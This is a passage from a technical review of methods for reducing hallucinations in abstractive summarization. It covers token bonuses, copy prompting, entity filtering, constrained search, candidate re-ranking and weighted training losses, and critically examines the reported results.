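Iyer and Caragea (2026), in *BLooP*, point out that fast software for running language models does not store the full attention weights that LargePiG needs. Their own method uses only the text. Before the model writes, BLooP lists every pair of adjacent tokens within the sentences of the source. At each step it changes the model's raw score L for a possible next token v:

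L′(v) = L(v) + α if the previous token followed by v is on the list

L′(v) = L(v) if it is not

Adding α to a token's raw score multiplies its probability by e^α relative to any token without the bonus. All tokens that would continue a source pair get the same bonus, so their relative order does not change. BLooP adds no bonus when the highest-scoring token is the one that ends the summary.

Iyer and Caragea chose α and the beam width for each model using about 1,100 CNN/DailyMail articles. These are the settings, with the ROUGE scores on that dataset before and after adding BLooP:

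| Model | α | e^α | Beam width | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 20 | 12 | 40.2 → 40.4 | 17.0 → 18.1 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 4 | 55 | 5 | 36.8 → 38.0 | 13.5 → 16.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 403 | 4 | 35.3 → 35.0 | 13.1 → 15.1 |

The bonus changed the model's first choice at about 7% to 15% of steps. A method that promotes word pairs from the article naturally scores higher on ROUGE-2 when the references reuse the article's wording. ROUGE-1 fell slightly for all three models when the source was the full text of scientific papers.

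In the human evaluation, annotators compared Llama's summaries of 50 articles, generated with and without BLooP. They found the BLooP summary more faithful in nine cases, the ordinary one more faithful in four, and no difference in 37. The paper calls this a significant improvement. But if BLooP made no difference, a split at least as uneven as nine to four would still occur by chance about 27% of the time. The result favors BLooP, but it is weak evidence of better faithfulness.

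BLooP could easily have allowed the false sentence about the world's oldest person, in which "died on" is the only word pair not in the article. After "died", the bonus goes to "a", because the article continues with "a few weeks after". With α at 3, "on" still scores higher than "a" if the model gave it more than 20 times the probability before the bonus. After "on", BLooP promotes "March", which helps complete the wrong date.

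A summary sentence can be false even when every pair of adjacent words in it appears in the source. In an article about the football club Sheffield Wednesday, chairman Dejphon Chansiri says that three men will form "a three-man sporting director by committee". Gemma with BLooP attributed this remark to Paul Aldridge, the departing chief executive, writing "Aldridge said the trio would form" the committee. "Aldridge said" appears elsewhere in the article, with a different quotation, and "said the" comes from the sentence about the chairman. Every pair in the false statement therefore received the bonus. Without BLooP, Gemma made a different mistake about the same passage, counting Aldridge as one of the three men. Iyer and Caragea present this article as an example where BLooP improved the summary on all their automatic measures.

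### Asking language models to quote

A simpler way to make a language model copy is to tell it to in the prompt. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, tried this for questions about a supplied text. They had found that, among six models in an existing dataset, those that copied more hallucinated less. Six models are too few to show that copying was the reason, so they tested three prompts.

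The first prompt instructs the model to select relevant sentences and put them in order. The second also allows short linking phrases. With the third, the model drafts an answer, reviews it for copying, faithfulness, relevance and fluency, and revises it until it copies enough. The table compares these with two ordinary prompts. The support score is the average score from two programs that check answers against the text. The rating comes from a language model that compares answers for two kinds of distortion, and a higher rating is better.

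| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B: support | Llama 3.1 8B: rating | DeepSeek-V3: support | DeepSeek-V3: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute the answer to the text | 70.7 | 1536 | 71.9 | 1477 |
| Answer with citations | 77.4 | 1485 | 74.6 | 1477 |
| Copied sentences only | 91.4 | 1542 | 91.0 | 1573 |
| Copied sentences with links | 82.0 | 1387 | 80.5 | 1390 |
| Draft and revise | 88.7 | 1550 | 88.9 | 1583 |

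Copied sentences pass a support check almost automatically, so the ratings are more informative than the high scores in those columns. Adding linking phrases to copied sentences gave the worst rating on both models, below ordinary answers. One guess is that the phrases, which were supposed to add no facts, sometimes asserted connections that the text does not make, as a word such as "therefore" can. With another model, Mistral 7B, the linked answers had the second-best rating.

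Long and colleagues then trained models to prefer the high-copying answers, using only 365 questions. They tested the models on FaithEval, where the supplied text contradicts common knowledge and the correct answer comes from the text. Accuracy was 92.8% on Llama 3 8B and 89.3% on Mistral 7B, compared with 80.2% and 77.1% for the strongest competing method, Context-DPO. The largest reported gain, 24.5 points, was on Llama 3.1, where the comparison did not include Context-DPO.

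The FaithEval result somewhat overstates how well the method works, because its training data included 241 questions from that benchmark, though these were excluded from the test. With Llama 3 8B, Context-DPO did better than the copying model on a second benchmark, but Context-DPO had been trained on that benchmark. The copying model still beat every other method that had not been trained on it, so its training helped with more than FaithEval questions.

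This is the best-supported recent case for teaching language models to copy, but it concerns question answering rather than summarization. The problem it targets may also be smaller in newer models, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually followed the supplied text in Jeripity Venkata's test, even when the text was false.

### Which errors better copying removes

Better copying helps most with errors inside a name or a phrase. It makes a model less likely to misspell a surname, substitute a familiar person for the one in the article, or alter a figure or a stock expression. Word pieces and pretraining had already made many of these errors rarer, so a new copy mechanism has less to fix.

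Models with better copy mechanisms still connect correct details wrongly, for example by giving a quotation to the wrong speaker or attaching a date to the wrong event. Of the methods tested on summaries, only guided attention addresses these errors directly, and the evidence for it comes from 100 articles. Models also still add outside information, because every method except strict sentence copying lets the generator write words that are not in the source. Copying more text does not fix missing context either, as the Arsenal summary shows. The copy mechanisms affect the choice of the next word or name, and none of them checks the finished sentence against the source.

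## Does it help to control which names, numbers and facts appear?

A program can check a name or number against the source much more easily than a whole sentence, so between 2017 and 2022 researchers tried to control these details directly. Some removed training examples with unsupported names, some deleted or blocked unsupported details as the model wrote, and others gave the model a list of facts taken from the source. In human evaluations, the summaries from these now outdated systems were usually somewhat more faithful but often less specific, and one system refused to summarize many of the articles.

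### What entity precision measures

To count invented names, Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, introduced a measure of entity precision:

entity precision = names in the summary that also occur in the source ÷ all names in the summary

A low score means that the model has added many names of its own. But as the sentence about Robert Downey Jr. showed, a high score does not mean that the summary is true. Zhu, Hinthorn and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing Factual Consistency of Abstractive Summarization*, print a football article in which Gareth Bale scores twice and Cristiano Ronaldo scores five goals. Here are three invented summaries of it, assuming that the article never mentions Portugal:

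| Summary | Names found in the article | Entity precision | Does the article support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bale scored twice and Ronaldo scored five | 2 of 2 | 100% | Yes |
| Ronaldo scored twice and Bale scored five | 2 of 2 | 100% | No |
| Ronaldo, from Portugal, scored five | 1 of 2 | 50% | Not the part about Portugal |

The second summary swaps the two players' roles and still gets a perfect score, while the third contains nothing false but gets only half marks. Real systems make the same kind of error as the second summary. A sequence-to-sequence model wrote that Bale had scored five. From another article, BottomUp wrote that Valerie Braham "was one of 17 people killed" in terror attacks in Paris, when it was her husband, Philippe, who was killed. Nan and colleagues knew that their measure could not catch such errors and left checking the relations between entities to later work.

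The measure is also lenient about names. It counts a name as found if any of its words, apart from words such as "the", occurs in the source. "Barack Obama" therefore matches an article that has only "Obama", and "Nigel Goldsmith" matches the article about Zac Goldsmith.

Scores from different studies are hard to compare. Nan and colleagues found that 79% of the names in XSum's reference summaries appear in the source articles. In *Faithful to the Document or to the World?*, Dong, Wieting and Verga (2022) found that only 21% to 40% of the entities in the reference summaries do, depending on the type of entity. The results probably differ because the teams counted different entities and had different rules for what qualified as a match.

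### Removing unsupported names from the training data

Nan and colleagues suspected that models invent names largely because the reference summaries contain names that the articles lack. They therefore deleted every reference sentence with such a name. An XSum reference has only one sentence, so the whole example had to go. The filter removed 34% of XSum's training examples but only about 0.1% of those in CNN/DailyMail. (Other researchers keep such examples and give them less weight.)

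They then trained BART on the original and the filtered data. On XSum, filtering raised entity precision from 93.6% to 98.2%, so the share of names in the summaries that were missing from the article fell from 6.4% to 1.8%. ROUGE-1 hardly changed, going from 45.6 to 45.4. On CNN/DailyMail, precision was already 99.4% before filtering.

In a further version, BART learned to list the important names before writing the summary, so that it could refer back to them. This raised precision on XSum to 99.0%, but ROUGE-1 fell to 43.4. Nan and colleagues think the longer, more complex output may have hurt the summaries.

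One XSum article describes a study of coffee drinkers in Italy and the Netherlands. The model trained on the original data compared them with people in the UK, which the article never mentions. The model trained on the filtered data left out the UK, but also Italy and the Netherlands, and wrote only that the desire to drink coffee "may be encoded in our DNA".

The team measured these gains on the easier part of XSum, leaving out the third of the test set whose references fail the same filter. The filter doesn't check dates and numbers because their wording varies too much, so it would not have caught the unsupported "2016" in the BBC's sentence about Zac Goldsmith. Nobody judged whether the new summaries were more faithful overall.

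### Writing a list of names first, then editing it

*Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization* (Narayan, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) uses the list of names to influence what the summary says. Its system, FROST, is a version of PEGASUS trained on reference summaries that each begin with an "entity chain", a list of the names, dates and numbers in that summary, in order.

For a new article, the model first writes its own chain. A program then deletes every entry, or part of an entry, that does not appear in the article. Finally, the model writes the summary as a continuation of the edited chain.

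In one example, the article reports that the football club Walsall has signed a defender called Leahy from Falkirk. FROST first produced the chain "Walsall, Falkirk, Liam Leahy, two" and a summary in which Liam Leahy signed a two-year deal. The program deleted "Liam" and "two" from the chain. The model then used the remaining chain to write that Walsall "have signed Falkirk defender Leahy on a free transfer".

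The deletion removed a false first name, since the player is Luke Leahy, but it also removed a true detail, since the contract was for two years according to the reference. The new summary also adds a free transfer, which was never in the chain. When the team repeated the procedure with a model trained on filtered data, the summary ended "for an undisclosed fee" instead. A transfer can't be both free and for an undisclosed fee, so at least one of these endings is invented. Neither is an entity that the deletion step could control.

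The team tested faithfulness on summaries of 50 XSum articles whose references contain at least one entity missing from the article. Three people rated each summary from 1 to 5. About two thirds of the test articles have such references, and the last two columns of the table cover all of these articles. The team's filter was stricter than Nan and colleagues' because it covered dates and numbers, and it kept only 31% of the training examples.

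| Model | Training data | Faithfulness | Overall quality | Entities found in the article (%) | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS | All | 3.15 | 2.93 | 36.1 | 48.9 |
| FROST | All | 3.31 | 2.81 | 35.7 | 49.0 |
| FROST with deletion | All | 3.53 | 3.13 | 74.6 | 44.9 |
| PEGASUS | Filtered | 3.37 | 3.09 | 50.1 | 44.7 |
| FROST | Filtered | 3.55 | 3.16 | 49.1 | 44.3 |
| FROST with deletion | Filtered | 3.85 | 3.46 | 82.6 | 42.9 |

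Writing a chain did little to improve faithfulness until the program edited the chain, because the model had learned to write chains from references that contain unsupported names. Filtering and deletion together raised the rating by a statistically significant 0.7 points over PEGASUS. Neither step alone made a significant difference, which is unsurprising with only 50 articles. No two models differed significantly on a second set of 50 articles, each of which contains every entity in its reference.

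ROUGE-1 fell by about six points. Much of that drop was unavoidable, since a summary that leaves out the reference's unsupported names overlaps with it less. The raters did not seem to miss the omitted details, and gave the combined method the highest score for overall quality too.

The edited chain influences the summary, but the model doesn't always follow it. Even after deletions from the chain, about a quarter of the entities in the summaries from the model trained on all the data were missing from the article. A chain of real names can also lead to a false sentence. When given the chain "Brent Crude, Unions" for an article about Lord Browne, a former head of BP, the model attributed a warning about oil costs to "the former chief executive of the Unions".

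A user could follow the same procedure with a current language model, without training it, by asking for a list of names and figures, deleting those missing from the document, and requesting a summary that uses only the rest. The 2021 ratings are a poor guide to how much this would help, because PEGASUS had learned to imitate BBC opening sentences.

### Blocking unsupported words during the search

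King, Shen and colleagues (2022) begin *Don't Say What You Don't Know* by explaining why models guess. All 43 of the XSum reference summaries they examined about football signings gave the player's full name, and 88% gave the position, although the articles often lack these details. A model trained on such summaries adds a detail whenever its best guess is more probable than omitting it. Since only 12% of the summaries omit the position, a model that gives "midfielder" a probability of 30% will write it, even though the guess is probably wrong.

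In one case, Cheltenham Town had signed the striker Brian Graham on a free transfer, but the article did not give his first name, his position or the terms of the deal. BART generated a summary in which the club had signed "midfielder Scott Graham on loan until the end of the season".

The team's method, PINOCCHIO, changes the beam search and leaves the trained model alone. Before the search accepts a word, PINOCCHIO runs eight simple checks on it, and the word needs to pass only one. The checks are of three kinds:

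- Confidence: the model puts most of the probability on a few words.
- Attention: the source words with the most attention resemble the new word.
- Frequency: the word is so common, like "the", that it is unlikely to be a hallucination.

If a word fails all eight checks, PINOCCHIO blocks that continuation. If it blocks all the leading continuations, it backtracks by removing the last word from every partial summary and searching again without those words. If it backtracks too many times, it produces no summary. It also discards finished summaries that required backtracking several times and in which the model had low confidence in its words.

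In one article, the police called some tablets "as yet unidentified". BART's summary called them ecstasy tablets, while PINOCCHIO's referred to an "unidentified" drug.

Annotators rated the summaries from 1 to 5 for consistency with the source. The next table shows how many outputs received a 5. It covers XSum and a second task, in which the model writes a short description of a scientific concept from research papers. (The counts follow from the paper's percentages.)

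| Task and method | Fully consistent | Rated below 5 | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum: BART | 81 | 201 | 0 |
| XSum: BART with PINOCCHIO | 89 | 122 | 71 |
| Concepts: BART | 56 | 212 | 0 |
| Concepts: BART with PINOCCHIO | 82 | 125 | 61 |

On XSum, the share of fully consistent summaries rose from 28.7% to 42.2%, but their number rose by only eight. Most of the improvement came from refusing to summarize articles that BART had tended to summarize badly. On the concept descriptions, the method produced 26 more fully consistent outputs, so the blocking itself helped more there. Fluency fell slightly on both tasks, from 4.79 to 4.65 on XSum and from 4.54 to 4.34 on the descriptions.

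PINOCCHIO also refused often on the full test sets, giving no summary for 26% of XSum articles and 60% of the concept descriptions. It refused only 0.4% of CNN/DailyMail articles, where it rarely blocked anything. A refusal is better than a false summary if a person can read the article instead, but it is less useful in a system that has to summarize everything.

The confidence check can let through a word that the model is confident about only because it has memorized a phrase, such as "Khan" after "Sadiq". A word needs to pass only one of the checks. The checks also needed tuning by hand, and the settings that worked for BART did not work for PEGASUS. The attention checks would be as awkward to run on current language models as LargePiG would be.

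### Choosing the summary with the right numbers

Numbers are worth checking because a reader is unlikely to notice a plausible wrong one. *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Zhao, Cohen and Webber, 2020) describes HERMAN, a program that checks dates, times, percentages, sums of money and other quantities. After beam search produces several complete candidate summaries, HERMAN scores the quantities in each and picks the highest-scoring summary, without editing it.

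The team trained HERMAN using XSum's reference summaries as correct examples and made incorrect ones by replacing each quantity with another of the same type from the article. This trains the program to detect a number that belongs elsewhere in the article, but prepares it poorly to detect invented numbers. About 55% of XSum's references contain a quantity, but fewer than 16% contain one that also occurs in the article, so many of the "correct" examples must contain unsupported numbers.

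With BART, the summaries HERMAN chose contained slightly more quantities on average than the original summaries (0.92 against 0.89), so it did not succeed just by avoiding numbers. ROUGE-1 recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the summary, fell from 49.6% to 47.9%, while precision, the share of the summary's words that appear in the reference, rose from 41.5% to 43.5%. But always picking the shortest candidate gave a higher overall ROUGE-1 score than HERMAN did, 45.4 against 44.8.

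In a small human test, three volunteers compared 37 pairs of summaries that differed in one quantity. All three agreed on 19 pairs, preferring HERMAN's choice in 12 and the original choice of BART or another system in 7. The other 18 pairs divided equally. If HERMAN made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 7 would occur about 36% of the time.

In 21 of the 37 pairs, at least two volunteers judged both summaries equally unfaithful. Re-ranking cannot help when every candidate is wrong. In one article, shares in the bookmaker Paddy Power Betfair had fallen by more than 5%, but the figures in the two summaries were 6% and 7%. In another, a tax on insurance was to rise from 6% to 9.5%. All three volunteers preferred HERMAN's summary, in which premiums would rise "by 9.5%", to one with a rise of 9%. The preferred summary is still false, because the 9.5% in the article is the new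 tax rate and not the increase in premiums.

### Giving the model facts instead of names

Errors like these are in how details relate to each other, so some researchers gave the model whole relations. *Faithful to the Original* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2017) describes the earliest such system, FTSum, which shortens the first sentence of a news story to a headline of about eight words.

FTSum begins by extracting facts from the sentence, mostly as a subject, a verb and an object. One sentence in the test data reports that the repatriation of Bosnian Muslims "was postponed friday" after the UN's refugee agency pulled out of a joint scheme to return them. The extracted facts are:

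- repatriation / was postponed / Friday
- the refugee agency / pulled out of / the first joint scheme

The extraction program finds no complete fact in about 15% of sentences. For these, a grammatical parser supplies pairs such as a subject and its verb.

One encoder reads the sentence and another reads the facts. The decoder has separate attention over each, and so gets two context vectors at every step. A learned gate g, with values between 0 and 1, combines them:

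context = g × sentence context + (1 − g) × fact context

By the end of training, the average gate value was 0.415, which put more weight on the facts than on the sentence they came from.

Without the facts, the model tended to take the nearest noun as the subject or object of a verb, so it wrote that Bosnian Muslims had been postponed and that the agency had pulled out of Bosnia. FTSum, which was given the facts, wrote "repatriation of bosnian moslems postponed".

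The paper reports an 80% reduction in "fake" summaries. The figure comes from a manual check of 100 sentences:

| System | Faithful | Fake | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 68 | 27 | 5 |
| FTSum | 87 | 6 | 7 |

The fall from 27 to 6 is a 78% reduction, which is too large to be chance and is the largest improvement in this group of studies. But neither FTSum nor the attention-only model had a copy mechanism. The team left copying to future work, so the test does not show how much a copying model would gain from the facts. The gain could still be substantial, since a copy mechanism does not stop a model from attaching a verb to the wrong noun.

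The facts sometimes led the model to leave information out of the summary. One source sentence reported that the shuttle Atlantis had separated from the Mir space station after three days of tests. FTSum's headline mentioned only the separation because the model relied on the first of two long facts.

Writing a headline from one sentence is also much easier than summarizing an article. FASum, built by Zhu and colleagues, extends the idea to whole articles. The extraction program finds an average of 165 facts in a CNN/DailyMail article and 85 in an XSum article. FASum joins these facts into a graph where every subject, relation and object is a point, and lines connect each relation to its subject and object. A second network computes a vector for each point from its neighbours, and the decoder attends to these vectors as well as to the article.

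Zhu and colleagues removed the graph from their model to test its effect. The full model, FASum, scored higher than the version without the graph on FactCC, an automatic consistency classifier, by 2.8 points on CNN/DailyMail and 0.9 points on XSum. FASum's XSum summaries also contained more new wording than BottomUp's, so it did not get its scores simply by copying more.

The XSum result is weak evidence. When King and colleagues compared FactCC with their own annotations on that dataset, it picked the summary the annotators preferred only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. The graph may also limit the gain because its lines have no direction. "Porto beat Bayern" and "Bayern beat Porto" produce the same graph, so the model still has to learn from the article's text who won.

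### Should a summary leave out true additions?

A filter that removes every unsupported name also removes correct background information. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) argues that this can make summaries worse. In one of its examples, the source article describes a "Mr Juncker" speaking to the European Parliament about asylum seekers. BART's summary called him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". His title and first name are not in the article, but both are correct and help readers who do not know who he is.

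They checked 2,838 entities in 800 of BART's XSum summaries, using Wikipedia and web searches where the article was not enough. The article supported 67.7% of the entities. Another 15.5% were unsupported but true, and 14.8% were unsupported and either false or impossible to verify. In the remaining 1.9%, the summary misused an entity from the article. Deleting all the unsupported entities would therefore have removed slightly more true details than false or unverifiable ones.

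Dong and colleagues make a similar case about the reference summaries. In XSum, 59.9% of the places named in the references do not occur in the article. But when the team looked up the article's entities in Wikidata, a public database of facts, they found that 31.6% of the missing places were linked directly to one of those entities. For instance, an article about a fire in Wimblington does not name the county, but Wikidata links the village to Cambridgeshire.

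The reply to this objection is that a summary is meant to convey its source. Nan and colleagues define a consistent summary as one that contains only statements derivable from the source. By that definition, the county and Juncker's first name are errors, even if they are helpful. Maynez and colleagues favoured allowing true additions, but said in 2020 that there was no agreement on the question. It is still unsettled. FaithBench's annotators gave harmless additions a separate label, whereas Vectara's leaderboard instructs models to use only the information in the article.

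The stricter definition is safer for a reader who wants to know what a document contains, mainly because programs have trouble telling true additions from false ones. Cao, Dong and Cheung built a classifier to separate the two. It compares how probable an entity is with and without the article, and checks whether the entity appears in the article. When it sorted entities into supported, true but unsupported, and false, it identified only 56% of the false ones, so a system that relied on it to keep true additions would also keep many false ones.

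The classifier was still useful in training. The team penalized BART for reference entities that the classifier labeled false, but not for true additions. With the stronger of two penalties, the share of entities absent from the article fell from 42.0% to 32.8%, and the estimated share of true entities rose from 82.8% to 92.5%. The 92.5% is probably too high, because the same classifier was used for both the penalty and the score. Scores from an independent program that checks the grammatical relations in a summary against the article also rose, from 34.6 to 40.8. ROUGE-1 fell by two points.

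Another option is to allow an addition only if the system can trace it to a record. One summary of the Wimblington fire article placed the recycling centre in Oxfordshire. A second model with access to Wikidata's facts corrected this to Cambridgeshire, and a reader could check the correction against the same record. Among entities in XSum's reference summaries that the articles do not support, such corrections raised the share that the generated summaries got right from 68.7% to 73.4%. Databases change, however, so an addition can be true when the model writes the summary but wrong for the article. Dong and colleagues note that Wikidata listed Joe Biden as president of the United States when they did their work, while XSum's articles date from 2010 to 2017.

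## What happens when training gives less weight to unfaithful examples?

Nan and colleagues deleted references with unsupported names. Other researchers instead gave doubtful references, or doubtful words, less weight in training. This usually made the summaries somewhat more faithful. In the most direct comparison, checking each reference word against the article worked much better than dropping the references that the model found hard to predict. Most of the tests date from 2020 to 2024 and used models that are now outdated. Recent work on language models tends to correct or replace the references instead.

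### The weighted loss

These methods multiply each word's loss, −log p(word), by a weight w and add up the results:

loss = Σ −w × log p(word)

The weight is 1 for a word that the source supports, and it falls towards 0 for a word that a program judges to be unsupported. Some methods instead give all the words in a reference summary the same weight.

In a hypothetical five-word reference summary, the source supports four words, which have losses of 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. The model gives the fifth, unsupported word a probability of 1%, so its loss is 4.6. That is 72% of the total loss of 6.4, so the quickest way to reduce the loss is to learn to guess that word. Giving the word a weight of 0 reduces the total to 1.8, all of it from supported words.

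Giving the whole reference a low weight instead makes it count for less relative to other references, but it still trains the model mostly to guess. With a weight of 0.25 for every word, the total is 1.6, and the unsupported word still accounts for 72% of it.

### Dropping references that are hard to predict

The simplest way to choose the weights is to use the loss itself. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, set w to 0 for the references with the highest loss and to 1 for the rest.

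They start from the fact that −log p has no upper limit. If a model gives any reference a probability of zero, its loss is infinite, so it has to reserve some probability for every odd reference in the data. They illustrate this by fitting one bell curve to a large group of points and a smaller group far to the right. Ordinary training puts its peak between the two groups, where there is hardly any data.

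Kang and Hashimoto would rather minimize how easily the best possible classifier could tell the model's output from human writing. The measure for this is the total variation distance, TV, which runs from 0 to 1, so a few odd references can change it only slightly. It is hard to minimize directly, but they prove that training on part of the data puts a limit on it. If c is the fraction of the data left out, then:

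TV² ≤ ½ KL + 2c + c²

KL measures how far the model's probabilities are from the remaining data, and ordinary training on that data reduces it. Suppose a model matches 90% of the data perfectly and gives the other 10% a probability of zero. Its ordinary loss is infinite. With that 10% left out, KL is zero and the formula guarantees that TV is at most 0.46. (The true value is 0.1.)

The proof holds no matter which examples the program leaves out, so it does not show that the hard ones are unfaithful. To test whether they are, Kang and Hashimoto checked 300 headlines from Gigaword, a large set of news texts paired with headlines. About 35% contained facts missing from the text, such as the day Microsoft released some software. These had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the others. More than 80% of the headlines with a loss above 40 contained new facts.

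Training begins on all the data, because early losses carry little information and the model can learn to write fluently even from faulty headlines. The program then tracks the last 10,000 losses and skips every example whose loss is above a cutoff. On Gigaword, the cutoff removed 60% of the examples. Only about 35% of the headlines contained new facts, so at least two fifths of the removed examples must have been faithful.

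Crowd workers rated how much of each generated headline's information appeared in the text. The average was 3.79 for the new method, 3.51 for an ordinary model with beam search and 3.63 for the human-written headlines. But the new method also sampled many headlines and picked one from the most probable tenth, so the ratings don't show how much of the gain came from truncation. Without this extra step, truncation scored 23.2 on ROUGE-L, slightly above the 22.8 for two ways of sampling from the ordinary model.

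### Hard words and unfaithful words

The weakness of loss truncation is that faithful words can be hard to predict. Unusual but accurate paraphrases and rare names from the article both have a high loss. An unsupported word can also have a low loss if it often follows the words before it.

Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, measured how well the loss separates good references from bad ones. They trained BART on five datasets and counted a reference as bad if it contained a name, date or number missing from the source. After one pass through XSum, the average loss was 0.049 for bad references and 0.043 for good ones. On CNN/DailyMail, the averages were 0.134 and 0.112. The two groups overlap too much for any cutoff to separate them cleanly. Most words in a reference are not names, dates or numbers, and these other words largely determine its average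 loss.

Flores and Cohan therefore based the cutoff only on the loss for names, dates and numbers, though they still dropped the entire example when that loss was too high. On CNN/DailyMail, the average loss for these words was 1.84 when they were unsupported and 1.45 when they were supported. On XSum the order was reversed, with 0.95 for unsupported words and 1.35 for supported ones. Their starting model had already been trained on XSum, so it had probably learned to expect many of the unsupported names. This fits the finding by Goyal and colleagues that BART learns such details late in training. Once the model has learned them, a high loss can no longer be used to identify them.

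The next table includes Cochrane, a set of medical abstracts with summaries by experts. Some of these summaries state how recent the evidence is even though their abstracts give no date, and models trained on them add wrong dates. The middle column shows the percentage of outputs with at least one name, date, number or medical condition missing from the source.

| Dataset and training | Outputs with an unsupported entity (%) | ROUGE-L |
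|---|---|---|
| Cochrane: ordinary | 69.3 | 44.7 |
| Cochrane: loss truncation | 42.7 | 37.6 |
| Cochrane: cutoff based on entities | 20.6 | 21.8 |
| CNN/DailyMail: ordinary | 68.1 | 29.9 |
| CNN/DailyMail: loss truncation | 58.8 | 29.0 |
| CNN/DailyMail: cutoff based on entities | 61.3 | 29.7 |
| XSum: ordinary | 76.9 | 35.2 |
| XSum: loss truncation | 72.6 | 36.4 |
| XSum: cutoff based on entities | 75.5 | 34.5 |

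On Cochrane, the new cutoff greatly reduced unsupported entities but also halved ROUGE-L, which suggests that the summaries lost much useful content too. On the two news datasets, the cutoff did slightly worse than plain truncation. Deleting the reference sentences that contained unsupported entities worked far better on CNN/DailyMail, where it lowered the rate to 32.0% and raised ROUGE-L to 34.5. No human judges rated these outputs, and the measure, like entity precision, does not account for how the names are related.

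Goyal and colleagues applied the cutoff to single words. They trained BART on XSum normally for 5,000 steps, then for another 5,000 ignored the half of the words with the highest loss. According to an automatic classifier, the summaries contained fewer errors than those from ordinary training, while ROUGE stayed about the same. Dropping whole references with an equivalent cutoff brought no improvement. They reason that a 20-word summary may have only three or four wrong words, which barely change its average loss.

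In one XSum reference, the rugby player Jack Lam has signed a two-year contract with a Championship club until 2018. The article does not give his first name or the end date. The cutoff correctly removed "Jack", "Championship" and "2018" from the loss. It also removed "two" but kept "year", because "year" is easy to predict after "two". The model therefore still learned to complete an unsupported detail that it was no longer learning to start.

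### Checking the words against the article

Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, set the weights by comparing each reference summary with its article. Their entailment classifier checks grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. In one of their examples, a summary mentions seven games and an arrest. The classifier should accept the link between "seven" and "games" but reject one that makes the games the thing arrested. A word gets a weight of 0 if the classifier rejects any relation that involves it.

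The classifier was trained on 2,000 of the XSum summaries that annotators had marked for hallucinations in the study by Maynez and colleagues. It reached 78.7% balanced accuracy on other summaries from that collection, compared with 65.6% for a classifier trained only on whether each summary as a whole was faithful. Versions trained on artificial errors, such as swapped names, did little better than guessing, because real XSum errors look different.

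The classifier found 84% of the unsupported words, but 38% of the words it marked were supported. Masking with this classifier therefore also removes some good training material. The researchers chose this version for its results on the test data, so its true performance is probably a little lower.

The researchers trained BART further on 50,000 XSum examples in three ways. Seven people then judged whether each summary was factual for a set of 50 articles. The human score is the average percentage who said yes, and the two error rates come from the classifier.

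| Training | Human score (%) | Words marked wrong (%) | Summaries marked wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.4 | 32.2 | 74.0 |
| Loss truncation | 39.1 | 31.1 | 70.9 |
| Masking unsupported words | 46.5 | 23.7 | 61.4 |

Masking improved the human score by nine points, while loss truncation improved it by less than two. The human score is more convincing than the error rates, because the classifier used to measure those rates also chose which words to mask. But 50 articles are too few for a precise estimate, and even with masking, the judges called the summaries factual less than half the time. The paper does not report ROUGE for these models, so we don't know how much content, if any, their summaries lost.

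### What a masked word leaves unlearned

When a word has a weight of 0, its loss is zero whatever the model predicts, so training neither discourages a guess nor rewards an alternative. Cao, Dong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning with Rejection for Abstractive Text Summarization* that a model trained this way does not learn the right word to generate.

In one example, the BBC's reference summary says that a planned cancer research centre in Manchester has received £12.8m from the government, but the article gives no amount. BART's six best candidate summaries all say that the University of Manchester has been awarded money for the centre, and each gives a different sum, from £1.2m to £5m.

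Suppose a program masks "12.8" in that reference. The other words still train the model to write that the plans have received a sum in pounds, and to continue the sentence once the number is there. For the number, the model can only rely on what it has learned from other references, many of which state amounts, so it will probably write one. To avoid guessing, it would have to word the sentence differently several words earlier, which masking a number does not train it to do.

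Cao and colleagues instead let the model learn when to reject a word. At each name or number, it sets a rejection probability r, and the loss becomes:

loss = (1 − r) × ordinary loss − α × log(1 − r)

The factor 1 − r acts as the weight w, and the last term penalizes the model for rejecting too much. They set α to 1. For an unsupported word with an ordinary loss of 4.6, the total is lowest, at about 2.5, when r is 0.78, which gives a weight of 0.22. If the ordinary loss is below 1, as it is for the four supported words in the earlier example, the total is lowest when r is 0.

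This method also relies on the loss and can reject a word that is merely hard to predict. But the model has to set r before it sees the reference word, so it learns which contexts tend to lead to unsupported details. The system uses this when it chooses among candidate summaries, penalizing those with high rejection probabilities. For the Manchester article, it chose a summary saying only that details of the new centre had been revealed.

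On XSum, Goyal and Durrett's classifier classified 43.4% of this system's summaries as faithful, compared with 34.6% for ordinary BART. With loss truncation that dropped 30% of the references, the figure was 36.4%, and ROUGE-1 fell from 45.1 to 44.1. In a separate test on human-annotated summaries, the model rejected 77.6% of the false additions. Part of the improvement comes from how the system selects its summaries, because training alone does not stop it from writing a number.

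### Scores and labels for whole references

In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multilingual Summarisation*, Qiu, Ziser and colleagues (2023) gave each reference summary a weight between 0 and 1 instead of keeping or dropping it. They wanted to train a summarizer in English and use it in languages for which it had seen no example summaries.

Each training example is weighted by a faithfulness score. To build a scorer for other languages, the team rated each XSum training example by the average of four English faithfulness measures, then selected the most and least faithful examples. They translated these into six languages and trained a classifier for each language to tell the two groups apart. The scorer, called mFACT, correlated moderately (0.45) with human preferences.

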